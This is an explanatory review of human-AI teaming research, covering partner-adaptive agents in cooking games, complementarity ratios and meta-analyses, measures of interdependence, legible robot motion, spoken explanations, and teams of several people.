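Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, assume that people reason about their partner to a limited depth. They use a kitchen where each dish needs one ingredient from each player's side. There are three possible salads, and the players have to settle on the same one without talking. Training takes place in levels:

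- Level 0 policies are written by hand. Each makes its own salad whatever its partner does.
- Level 1 agents train with Level 0 policies and learn to adapt to them.
- The Level 2 agent trains with a set of Level 1 agents and learns to work with partners that adapt.

The agents at each level stop learning before those at the next level start. This prevents an agent and its partner from developing conventions that only they understand, as they often do when both learn at once. Two agents that learned together in this kitchen succeeded every time with each other but only 19 per cent of the time with partners from other training runs.

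The agents learned two behaviours that nobody had programmed. Level 1 agents usually waited until their partner had committed to a salad, then made the same one. If two Level 1 agents were paired, both might keep waiting. The Level 2 agent broke this deadlock by going first, which it did in about 80 per cent of games, and its partner usually followed.

The Level 2 agent succeeded 82 per cent of the time with adaptive partners it had not encountered before, compared with 63 per cent for the same network trained only with Level 0 policies. Biswas and colleagues also retrained five other kinds of agent in levels, and all of them improved, with success rates rising from 35–56 per cent to 68–92 per cent. Three of them scored higher than the researchers' own design, so the benefit evidently comes more from the training partners than from the network.

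The researchers then had 25 people play with the Level 2 agent and with PACE, an earlier method that tries to identify its partner from recent play and was trained only with partners that don't adapt. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games with the Level 2 agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE ($p = 0.024$). Over the five games of a round, the rate rose with the Level 2 agent and stayed flat with PACE. The rate may have risen because the agent was learning about the person or because the person was learning to follow the agent. People also felt less rushed with the Level 2 agent and rated it more adaptive.

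Leading works only if the partner can follow. When Biswas and colleagues limited each artificial partner to some of the salads, the agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it, which tested whether the partner could use it. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched its complement after about 12 time steps, while the others took about 29 to fetch theirs. When the partner couldn't use the ingredient, the agent switched in 61 per cent of cases to a salad the partner could make.

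*ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents in a similar way for tasks where some conventions yield higher rewards than others. Its agent tries for the best convention first, persisting until an adaptive partner switches but giving way if the partner does not adapt. In tests with programs as partners, it scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than other methods with adaptive partners, but lost up to 5 per cent with rigid ones because trying for the best convention takes time.

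The idea that a good newcomer sometimes leads is older than these methods. In *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) studied an agent that knows more than its teammate and tries to influence its teammate's actions. Li and colleagues suggest a use for this in Team Space Fortress. Most people playing bait resembled B8, which scored at most 5.1 with the shooters in their main comparison, while B3 reached 8.1. An agent that only adapts to such a person is limited to the lower score. It could instead encourage them to play more like B3, if they can learn to.

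An agent that acts first and relies on its partner to follow can settle a difference in policy, but it may make a difference in intent worse. In the task Biswas and colleagues use, all three salads earn the same reward, so the agent can make any of them. If the person wanted the tomato salad, an agent that led would often make the wrong one. The agent in the study typically picks up its first ingredient at the fourth time step, when it has seen almost nothing that could reveal what the person wants. Biswas and colleagues leave such hidden goals to future work.

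## Does a high team score show that person and agent cooperated?

Researchers usually judge an agent that works with people by its team's score. But if two chefs serve seven soups, they may have passed onions to each other all game, or one may have made nearly all the soups while the other got in the way. Three questions help to tell such cases apart:

- Did the team score well?
- Did it score more than the better of the two would have without the other?
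- Did the two rely on each other's actions?

Suppose that in a cooking game an agent can make six soups by itself and a person can make three. Together they make seven, more than either could make alone. But they may never have passed each other an ingredient, and they would have made nine in two separate kitchens.

The agent that produces the highest team score can also be the one that takes the least account of its partner. In *Human–AI collaboration*, Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026) had 287 people play a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets for a joint score. One agent ignored which target the person was chasing. When targets were scarce, teams with this agent had the highest average score, just ahead of teams whose agent left the person's targets alone. But people's own scores were lowest with it, because it often took targets they were already chasing. When people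 chose between this agent and another, they picked it only 20 per cent of the time.

### Beating the better member

The complementarity ratio compares a mixed team with the best alternative to it:

$$C = \frac{S_{HA}}{\max(S_H, S_A)}$$

$S_{HA}$ is the score of the person and the AI together, $S_H$ is the human-only score and $S_A$ is the AI-only score. A ratio above one means that the combination did better than either alternative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two tasks in which people made the final decision after seeing an AI's prediction:

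| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 0.95 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 1.11 |

The AI's help raised people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 points, but the AI would have been more accurate without them. If researchers hadn't tested the AI alone, they would have counted this result as a success.

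Teams that include a language model can also have a ratio above one. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model and a conventional algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average. The two alternatives were a person with the algorithm and a language model with the algorithm, and the better of these scored 0.484, which gives a ratio of 1.10. Because both alternatives included the algorithm, the ratio reflects what the person and the language model added to each other.

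The ratio depends on what counts as an alternative. In Overcooked, "AI-only" could mean one agent working alone or two agents working together. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* reports that pairs of agents delivered about 7.5 dishes a game, far more than a person and an agent did, so the mixed team's ratio is below one when the alternative is two agents. In a kitchen where one chef can't make soup alone, a single agent scores zero, and the only useful comparison is with another pair. The ratio also can't rise far above one when one member is already very good. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect team has a ratio of only 1.05.

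### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size is a Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This puts experiments that measured different things on one scale. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*:

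| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better alternative | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both analyses found that people did better with AI than alone, but that the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The analyses share few experiments, so their agreement is good evidence that the result is not limited to older systems. However, the −0.35 comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

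Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat their better member by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short of their better member by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the results differed between the birds and the hotel reviews.

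The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 when they had to choose from a set of options and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, although the gain could be due to chance. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

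Both analyses provide little evidence about tasks that a person and an AI can only do together. The 2024 analysis excluded these tasks because it required scores for the person and the AI each working alone.

### Advice and conversation

If a person and an AI can only choose between their two answers, teaming up helps only when they make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 questions right. If they miss the same 20, choosing between their answers can't help, but if their mistakes never overlap, a perfect chooser would get all 100 right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that above a certain correlation between their errors, no rule for combining answers by confidence can beat the better member. The proof does not cover discussions that produce new answers.

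Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found evidence that conversation can do more than this. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5 per cent right alone, while GPT-4o got 71 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, got 39 per cent. Talking with a model raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 points with Llama. Adding these gains to the human average makes the team's accuracy very roughly 1.1 times that of its better member alone with GPT-4o, and 1.3 times with Llama.

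People also improved on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to earlier experiments with 1,621 people, some of whom received fixed advice from an AI and could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. This suggests that the conversation made the difference, but the two sets of experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

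### Choosing between two chess players

Between 2005 and 2008, some chess tournaments let people play with a program's help. These mixed teams, known as centaurs, consistently came first, although programs were already stronger than any human player. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such teams to study how a team might identify each partner's strengths. Maia, a network trained to imitate people's games, took the human role. Its partner, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself.

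Both partners proposed a move at each turn, and if they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two. The team played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish, and earned one point for a win and half a point for a draw. These are the average scores when the partners were about equally strong:

| Who chose the moves | Score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | – |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | – |
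| A chess expert (a stronger version of Stockfish) | 0.478 to 0.501 | 1.20 to 1.25 |
| A network trained to choose between the partners | 0.544 | 1.36 |
| An oracle that simulated the rest of the game | 0.799 | 2.00 |

At its strongest setting, the expert would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves. It did less well as a manager, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A move that sets up an attack doesn't help if neither partner can carry the attack out. The trained network was given the board position but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner to rely on in each kind of position.

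Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, facing stronger opponents. With the first version, the expert and the trained network still outscored Leela alone, but by less, and with the other two neither manager did. The oracle still scored well above Leela alone, and it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia seems to have helped in only a few important decisions, which makes those decisions hard for a manager to find.

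The oracle's scores are probably higher than a real manager could achieve. The oracle could simulate exactly how the opponent would reply, so some of its advantage came from predicting the opponent's moves rather than from knowing its own partners. The experiment also had no human players, and the partners could not discuss their moves.

### When one action makes another possible

None of these scores shows whether two players relied on each other. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before a player can take it, and its effects, the facts it makes true. Player $j$'s action at time $t$ and player $i$'s action $k$ steps later are interdependent if

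$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

Here $\text{add}$ stands for what the earlier action makes true and $\text{pre}$ for what the later one needs. The pair of actions is a constructive interdependence if the object involved also reaches the goal and does not go back and forth between the players. In the case of the onion on the counter:

1. The person puts an onion on the counter, which makes "onion on counter" true.
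2. The agent picks it up. It could not do this unless "onion on counter" was true, so the two actions are interdependent.
3. The agent puts the onion in the pot, and one of the players later serves the soup. The onion has reached the goal.
4. The person never got the onion back as a loose onion, and the agent had not held it before. The exchange is therefore constructive.

If the agent picks up the onion and puts it back for the person to collect, the exchange is a loop and does not count. If the agent walks past, the person has only tried to start an exchange.

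The measure can also cover help that a partner doesn't strictly need. In Biswas and colleagues' example of a search and rescue team, a nurse needs 100 time steps to treat a victim in a burning room, but only 20 if a firefighter puts the fire out first. But the result depends on how the designer describes the world. A nurse might hand a medical kit to a colleague to free her hands, then take it back and use it. The measure would exclude this as a loop unless the designer recorded that the handover was temporary.

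In Overcooked, the measure covers only actions such as picking up, putting down and serving, so it leaves out cooperation such as one chef stepping aside to let the other through.

### Two kitchens

In 2016, Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguished between tasks that require cooperation and tasks in which it is optional. Biswas and colleagues used one kitchen where cooperation is required, Forced Coordination, and one where it is optional, Counter Circuit.

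They recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Each person played 16 rounds with agents from four methods, all of which train an agent with a varied set of artificial partners. These are the averages with people:

| Kitchen and method | Points | Constructive exchanges | Attempts the agent did not take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optional cooperation** | | | |
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
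| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |
| **Required cooperation** | | | |
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The agents failed to take up 70 to 98 per cent of people's attempts in Counter Circuit, but only 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination. The count of attempts includes some objects that people did not mean as offers, and more than a third of attempts failed even in Forced Coordination, so some of the unused onions in Counter Circuit are probably weak evidence of how willing the agent was to cooperate. But that can't explain the whole difference between the kitchens.

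Scores and constructive exchanges had a correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The higher figure is unsurprising because a team in Forced Coordination can't score without cooperating. At 20 points a soup, the averages there come to about four exchanges per soup for every method, one for each of the three onions and one for the dish. In Counter Circuit, the averages come to less than one exchange per soup, and the score is almost no guide to how much the players relied on each other. When agents played with copies of themselves in that kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE averaged 10.23 constructive exchanges and HSP 1.82.

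People's impressions did not match the counts either. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, significantly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. But people may have noticed cooperation that the measure does not count, such as an agent getting out of their way.

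### Is it better to work separately?

An agent that ignores onions on the counter may have found a better way to make soup. When partners work separately, neither has to wait for the other, and a mistake by one does not delay the other. If working separately is also faster, having few exchanges is not a fault.

Biswas and colleagues argue that passing onions in Counter Circuit is more efficient than working separately but riskier, because it fails if the partner doesn't cooperate. They tested the agents with a scripted partner that always put onions on the counter for the agent. Over 50 runs, COLE averaged 0.60 constructive exchanges, compared with 4.43 if both players had followed the passing strategy. MEP averaged 0.83, compared with 6.59. The agents trained by HSP and Fictitious Co-Play took none of the onions and scored no points, so working separately was inefficient with this partner.

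This comparison only partly answers the objection. It gives how many exchanges a coordinated pair would have made but not how many soups, so it can't show how much faster passing would have been.

Their second test changed what the agents learned from. Biswas and colleagues retrained three kinds of agent with an added reward for constructive exchanges:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{teaming}}$$

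Exchanges rose throughout training, while the task score stayed about the same as without the added reward. So agents can learn to cooperate more without making less soup. But if passing onions is more efficient, their scores should have risen. The agents may have learned to pass onions without learning to save time by doing so, or passing may matter less in this kitchen than the researchers think. These experiments were preliminary, and the retrained agents did not play with people.

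There is better evidence that agents can miss a more efficient way of working together. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes an Overcooked kitchen for three agents in which a simple hand-written rule for passing objects works well. Agents from two standard training methods scored 63 and 68 per cent less than agents that followed the rule. The result shows that agents may work separately even when this loses them most of the reward they could get, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers chose this kitchen to illustrate it.

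For example, suppose passing an onion earns 10 points if the partner uses it and nothing otherwise, while working separately always earns 7. If the partner uses the onion with probability $q$, passing earns $10q$ on average, so it is better only if $q$ is above 0.7. Early in training, partners act almost at random and $q$ is low. Both agents therefore learn to work separately, and then have little chance to discover that they would earn more by passing. Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium.

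The same calculation applies to a person who is paired with one of these agents. If the agent ignores most of the onions the person puts out, the person does better to carry the onions themselves. The team may still score well, but only because the person has stopped trying to cooperate.

The four methods that Biswas and colleagues tested all predate the use of language models to write coordination policies. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Chirra and colleagues kept nearly all of their score when paired with unfamiliar programs in some kitchens. But those scores don't show whether the programs would pick up an onion that a person left for them.

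## What makes an agent easy for a person to work with?

Someone who stops passing onions to an agent because it ignores them can predict the agent only well enough to work around it. To plan work together, people also need to recognise what the agent is about to do while they still have time to respond. This is harder if the agent acts much faster than they can, or if its habits change.

### Keeping pace

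In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) changed only the speed of an Overcooked agent trained by self-play. In their first study, the agent chose an action on every frame of the game. In their second, it used the same policy but waited between actions for as long as people typically do.

After exclusions, 91 people had played 20 games each with the agent at machine speed, and 85 had done so with the agent slowed to human speed. Another 62 pairs of people played together. The complementarity ratio, which compares the human-AI team with the better of the human-only and AI-only teams, was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one. Even with the slowed agent, human-AI teams scored lower than teams of two people ($p = 0.04$) or two agents ($p = 0.03$).

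The rise in the ratio overstates how much the mixed teams gained, because the AI-only teams also slowed down and lost their lead over the human pairs. To use invented numbers, suppose that mixed teams delivered 3 soups a game in both studies, while AI-only teams fell from 23 to 4. The ratio would rise from 0.13 to 0.75 even though the mixed teams delivered no more soups. Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the agent did not improve the teams' overall performance.

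The division of work did change. People paired with the fast agent did more than the agent on all three tasks the researchers counted: putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. The slowed agent put more of the onions in the pot, and people did more of the plating and delivery. A measure of how evenly the two shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

A likely reason the faster agent did less of the work is that it had trained only with partners as fast as itself, a limitation that Roessling and colleagues point out. A person who stood still for many frames at a time put it in situations it had not encountered in training. An agent trained with partners of many different speeds might work well with people without slowing down. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unfamiliar difference in pace disrupts teamwork, but weaker evidence that fast agents are always hard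 to work with.

### Choosing as a person would

An agent can also copy the choices people make. In November 2026, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues tested this in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, using a game in which a person and an agent herd cows into a circle in the middle of a field. A cow stands still until a herder comes within 10 metres, then moves away. So the herders have to get behind each cow to drive it inwards, and they do best if they go after different cows.

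Three kinds of agent used the same model of movement and differed only in how they chose the next cow:

- Rule-based: this agent followed a rule that the researchers had drawn from watching people. It picks the cow at the smallest angle from its own position and leaves those closer to its partner. If two cows are nearly in line with the circle, it fetches the farther one first and collects the other on the way.
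- Trained with a human model: this agent learned by trial and error alongside the rule-based agent, which stood in for a person.
- Self-play: this agent learned in the same way, but alongside copies of itself.

Sixty-two students each played with one kind of agent, in games with three, four or five cows. The researchers then compared the agents' play with recordings of pairs of people. On a scale from zero to one, the rule-based agent's paths overlapped with people's usual paths by 0.069 more than those of the agent trained with a human model, and by 0.118 more than those of the self-play agent. With five cows, the three agents ranked in the same order for how human-like their choices of cow were, but with three cows, the two trained agents' choices were about equally human-like.

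The rule was drawn from people's play, so its resemblance to that play is not surprising. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues also expected people to herd more typically beside a more human-like partner, but the evidence for this is much weaker. People took similar paths whichever agent they had. Their choices differed between agents only when there were five cows. In that case, people with the rule-based agent chose more typically than those with the agent trained with a human model, but no more typically than those with the self-play agent. The researchers suggest that people compensated for the self-play agent's odd choices.

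The study ranks the agents by how closely they resemble people. It does not report how quickly the teams finished or what people thought of their partners, so it is unclear whether the most human-like agent was the best teammate.

### The partners people prefer

People's preferences between agents can differ sharply from their scores with them. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of the card game Hanabi with each of two agents, without knowing which was which. One was SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and the other was an Other-Play agent, trained to avoid private conventions.

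Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly ($p = 0.71$), but people preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and even considered it the better player. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference on the questionnaire. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 with the Other-Play agent and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

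Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Experienced players expect a partner to act on their hints. One participant said of the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people found this agent undemanding, but only because they had given up on working with it. Nineteen of the 29 participants considered themselves experienced, so a group of beginners might have preferred SmartBot less strongly.

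The same team tested a wider range of agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), in which 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings and did better than the rule-based agents. So people don't dislike all agents that learned to play by trial and error.

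The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, excluding one agent that played at random. Moves that looked plainly wrong annoyed people. They could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses after the agent played a card were for cards it had enough information to identify as unplayable.

Agents that discarded cards they should have known were playable also received lower ratings. The researchers estimate that each extra percentage point of such discards lowers an agent's rating by 9 points out of 35. The data give limited support for that estimate, because apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake more than about 0.5 per cent of the time in the games used to measure it.

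### Predictable and legible movement

A move can look wrong because the observer does not know its purpose. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that designers had often treated as one. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

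People write neatly when someone else has to read the result, but nobody expects the same neatness in a private diary.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give both properties a mathematical form. They assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost $C$ low, such as the length of its path. A path's predictability is $\exp(-C)$, so longer paths are less predictable. Legibility depends on the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G$ while the robot's hand is still on its way. When the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, this is

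$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto P(G)\, \frac{\exp\left(-C(S \to Q) - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$. Agents use much the same reasoning to infer a person's goal, but here the person is inferring the robot's. A path is more legible if the probability of the true goal is high along it, especially near the beginning.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand of two cups. Both are 60 cm in front of its hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The observer starts out thinking that either cup is equally likely, and every 5 cm of path adds one unit of cost. The hand can go straight to the cup, or swing out to the right first. This is how the two compare when the hand has moved 15 cm forward:

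| | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the hand | 2.5 cm to the right | 15 cm to the right |
| Distance still to go to the right-hand cup | 45.6 cm | 45.3 cm |
| Distance to the left-hand cup | 46.7 cm | 51.5 cm |
| Observer's probability for the right-hand cup | 55% | 78% |
| Length of the whole path | 60.8 cm | 66.5 cm |
| Predictability, relative to the straight reach | 1 | 0.32 |

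An observer would expect a robot to reach straight for the right-hand cup if that were its goal, but a quarter of the way there, the straight reach gives almost no sign of which cup it is heading for. The exaggerated reach makes the goal much clearer, but its path is 6 cm longer and less expected. If the cups were farther apart, a straight reach would reveal the goal sooner, and the robot would have less reason to exaggerate.

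Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a robot or a person reaching for one of two objects. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the legible motions, though the effect was small. The straight motions matched their expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for the robot. It is hard to make a robot predictable if people do not share an expectation of how it will move. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach, all five gave different answers, and one expected it to move one joint at a time.

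Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In a further test, people who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than people who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people made up tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. People coordinated best with legible motion, next best with predictable motion, and worst with paths planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything. The researchers had picked the least legible of several such paths, so a typical one would probably have hindered coordination less.

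The participants also rated the legible motion as more predictable, although by definition it was not. In a follow-up where people did not need to work out the robot's goal, they rated the straight motion as more predictable. People seem to call a partner predictable when they find it easy to work with, so questionnaire answers about predictability may partly measure ease of working together.

### Saying what comes next

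An agent can tell a person what it is doing instead of showing it through movement. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had an Overcooked agent make short announcements, such as "Now I'll" followed by its current sub-task. It did so when, for example, it changed sub-task or the person was in its way, but at most once every six seconds. Thirty-eight people each played four games in the Counter Circuit kitchen. Fourteen saw the announcements as text, ten heard them, and fourteen played with a silent agent.

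The announcements did not significantly change the scores, which averaged 114 with them and 125 without ($p = 0.14$). People with announcements seemed to improve faster from game to game, but that difference could also be due to chance. They started from lower scores, so they had more room to improve.

The clearest result was that hearing the agent speak weakened people's sense of partnership with it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 when it spoke, 4.3 when it used text and 4.7 when it was silent. Text may have done less harm partly because several people did not notice it.

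The agent chose its sub-task again at every time step, so an announcement could be out of date a moment after the agent made it. One participant noticed that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". People treat "I'll get the dish" as a commitment they can plan around, and an agent that plans only one step ahead cannot keep such a commitment. The quality of the synthetic voice, which varied between computers, may also have put people off. The group of listeners was small, with only ten people.

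Participants also wanted the agent to take account of them. One suggested that it should notice a person's mistake and wait or propose a fix. The same participant suggested that "Get out the way" would be more useful than "I'm trying to serve a plate". Another complained that they could not tell the agent to act differently. The agent's policy treated the person as little more than an obstacle on the map, so it could not comment on what the person was trying to do. To fix this, the agent would need some estimate of the person's intent, because better wording would not be enough.

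Other experiments show that the value of an explanation depends on who receives it. In one described by Fernandes and Sardinha, Rohan Paleja and colleagues found that status messages helped novices in a Minecraft task, but explanations made experts do worse. Participants still gave higher ratings to agents that explained themselves. The players in Fernandes and Sardinha's own study were mostly keen gamers, who may have worked out the agent's habits without help. In another experiment they describe, displaying a separate program's predictions of an Overcooked agent's next few moves did improve coordination. Such a forecast gives a partner more to plan with than the name of the agent's current job.

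### When an update breaks what people have learned

People also learn where an agent makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an AI system with a more accurate version can make the team perform worse, because the new version makes errors that the person has not learned to expect.

Suppose an AI system sorts 100 insurance claims, 80 of them routine and 20 unusual. The old version gets all the routine claims and half of the unusual ones right, or 90 claims. The person working with it has learned to accept its answers on routine claims and decide the unusual ones herself, and she gets 18 of those right.

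| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on 80 routine claims | 80 | 75 |
| AI right on 20 unusual claims | 10 | 19 |
| AI alone | 90 | 94 |
| Team, if the person keeps her old habit | 98 | 93 |

The update makes the AI better but the team worse. Even if the person learned to accept the new version's answers on unusual claims, the team would reach only 94. To get back to 98, she would have to find the five new errors among the routine claims, and checking all 80 would remove much of the reason for having the AI. If the developers had kept the old version's answers on routine claims and improved only its answers on unusual ones, the team would have done no worse than before.

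Later evidence supports the idea that a team depends on the person knowing where the agent fails. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, built a simulated self-driving car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway and badly in the leftmost one. They showed 160 people five short clips of its driving. Some people saw clips from which a computer model could learn to predict the car's actions well, and others saw less informative clips. Everyone then picked, from pairs of paused scenes, the scene in which they would take over from the car. People who had seen the more informative clips chose better ($p = 0.02$).

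After an update, a developer could use Menkes and colleagues' approach to show people the situations in which the new version behaves differently. This would be especially useful for agents built on language models, whose behaviour can change without notice to the people who work with them. Menkes and colleagues did not test an update, however, and their participants only said when they would take over. The clips also have to be chosen carefully. In a pilot study, people who had seen the car crashing tended to associate it with crashes and overlook the rest of its driving.

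### How human-like should an agent be?

Making an agent easier to work with can take away some of its advantages over people. Slowing the Overcooked agent removed the lead that AI-only teams had over human ones, and the legible reach takes a longer path. In their 2025 paper, Siu and colleagues discuss "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Observers first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as the move that turned the game. Siu and colleagues suggest that an agent on a team should either learn to avoid moves that look so wrong or explain them to its partner beforehand. AlphaGo had no partner, but in Hanabi a brilliant move can lose more points than it gains if the partner misreads it.

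An agent may not have to give up much performance if it acts like a human only where the person depends on it. For example, an Overcooked agent could fetch onions from its own side at full speed and slow down at the shared counter. None of these experiments tested such an agent, but the legible reach works on a similar principle, since the robot departs most from the efficient path where its goal would otherwise be unclear.

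Chirra and colleagues' hybrid Hanabi agent played well with a bot that follows human conventions, and it lost little of the skill it had gained from self-play.

The case for human-like behaviour also depends on how long the partnership will last. Someone who plays only one game with an agent has no time to learn its habits, so it helps if those habits are already familiar. Over a longer period, people can learn a lot about a partner that stays the same. In Team Space Fortress, people who kept one fixed partner caught up with those whose agent adapted to them. Someone who will work with an agent for a year may do better with an unfamiliar one that behaves consistently than with a human-like one that changes every month.

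## What happens when an agent joins a team of several people?

Most of the experiments so far paired one person with one agent, so the agent had to work out only one person's intent. In a larger group, people may want different things. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an agent that handles their project's email. Ana asks it to send the client the launch date today. Ben, who looks after the client, wants to wait until the tests finish, but he hasn't said so because his colleagues know he always waits. An agent that doesn't know this could understand Ana's request correctly and still be wrong to send the date.

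The assistance game represents what a person wants by a term $\theta$ that only they observe. With $n$ people there is a $\theta_i$ for each of them, and one simple way to write what would be best for the group is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, R(s, a; \theta_i)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the agent's action and $w_i$ is the weight that person $i$'s wishes carry. An agent that infers every $\theta_i$ correctly still lacks the weights. These depend on who is in charge of what, which teams seldom write down and which may change from one subject to the next.

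Most assistants have no good way to represent a team of several people. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built for one person that ended up involving others. They point out that standard chat formats put everything people type under a single "user" role, and that training rewards a good response to that user. The problems they found include assistants exposing one person's stored data to someone else who shared the assistant, and mistaking a bystander's speech for their owner's.

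### A human partner or an artificial one

An agent can also change how people treat one another. Some of that change begins with how a person behaves towards an artificial partner. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) measured this behaviour in pairs. In October 2024, they recruited people online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with either another participant or an agent built on GPT-4o, and did not reveal which until afterwards. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. The analysis covers 2,234 people and 11,024 ads.

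People working with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner, and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. By the researchers' measure, they left 17 per cent more of the writing to their partner. More of their messages were suggestions, instructions and plans, while human pairs used more of theirs to build rapport and express feelings.

People with an agent also submitted 50 per cent more ads per person. This figure divides a human pair's output by two, and the totals imply that a human pair still made more ads, about 7.7 against 5.8 for a person and an agent. On seven-point scales, a separate group of people rated the ads made with an agent 0.32 higher for text and 0.14 lower for images. The texts made with an agent were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, both kinds performed about equally well overall.

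Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the results can't show how much the agent added to what one person would have done without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* makes that comparison in an experiment where 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

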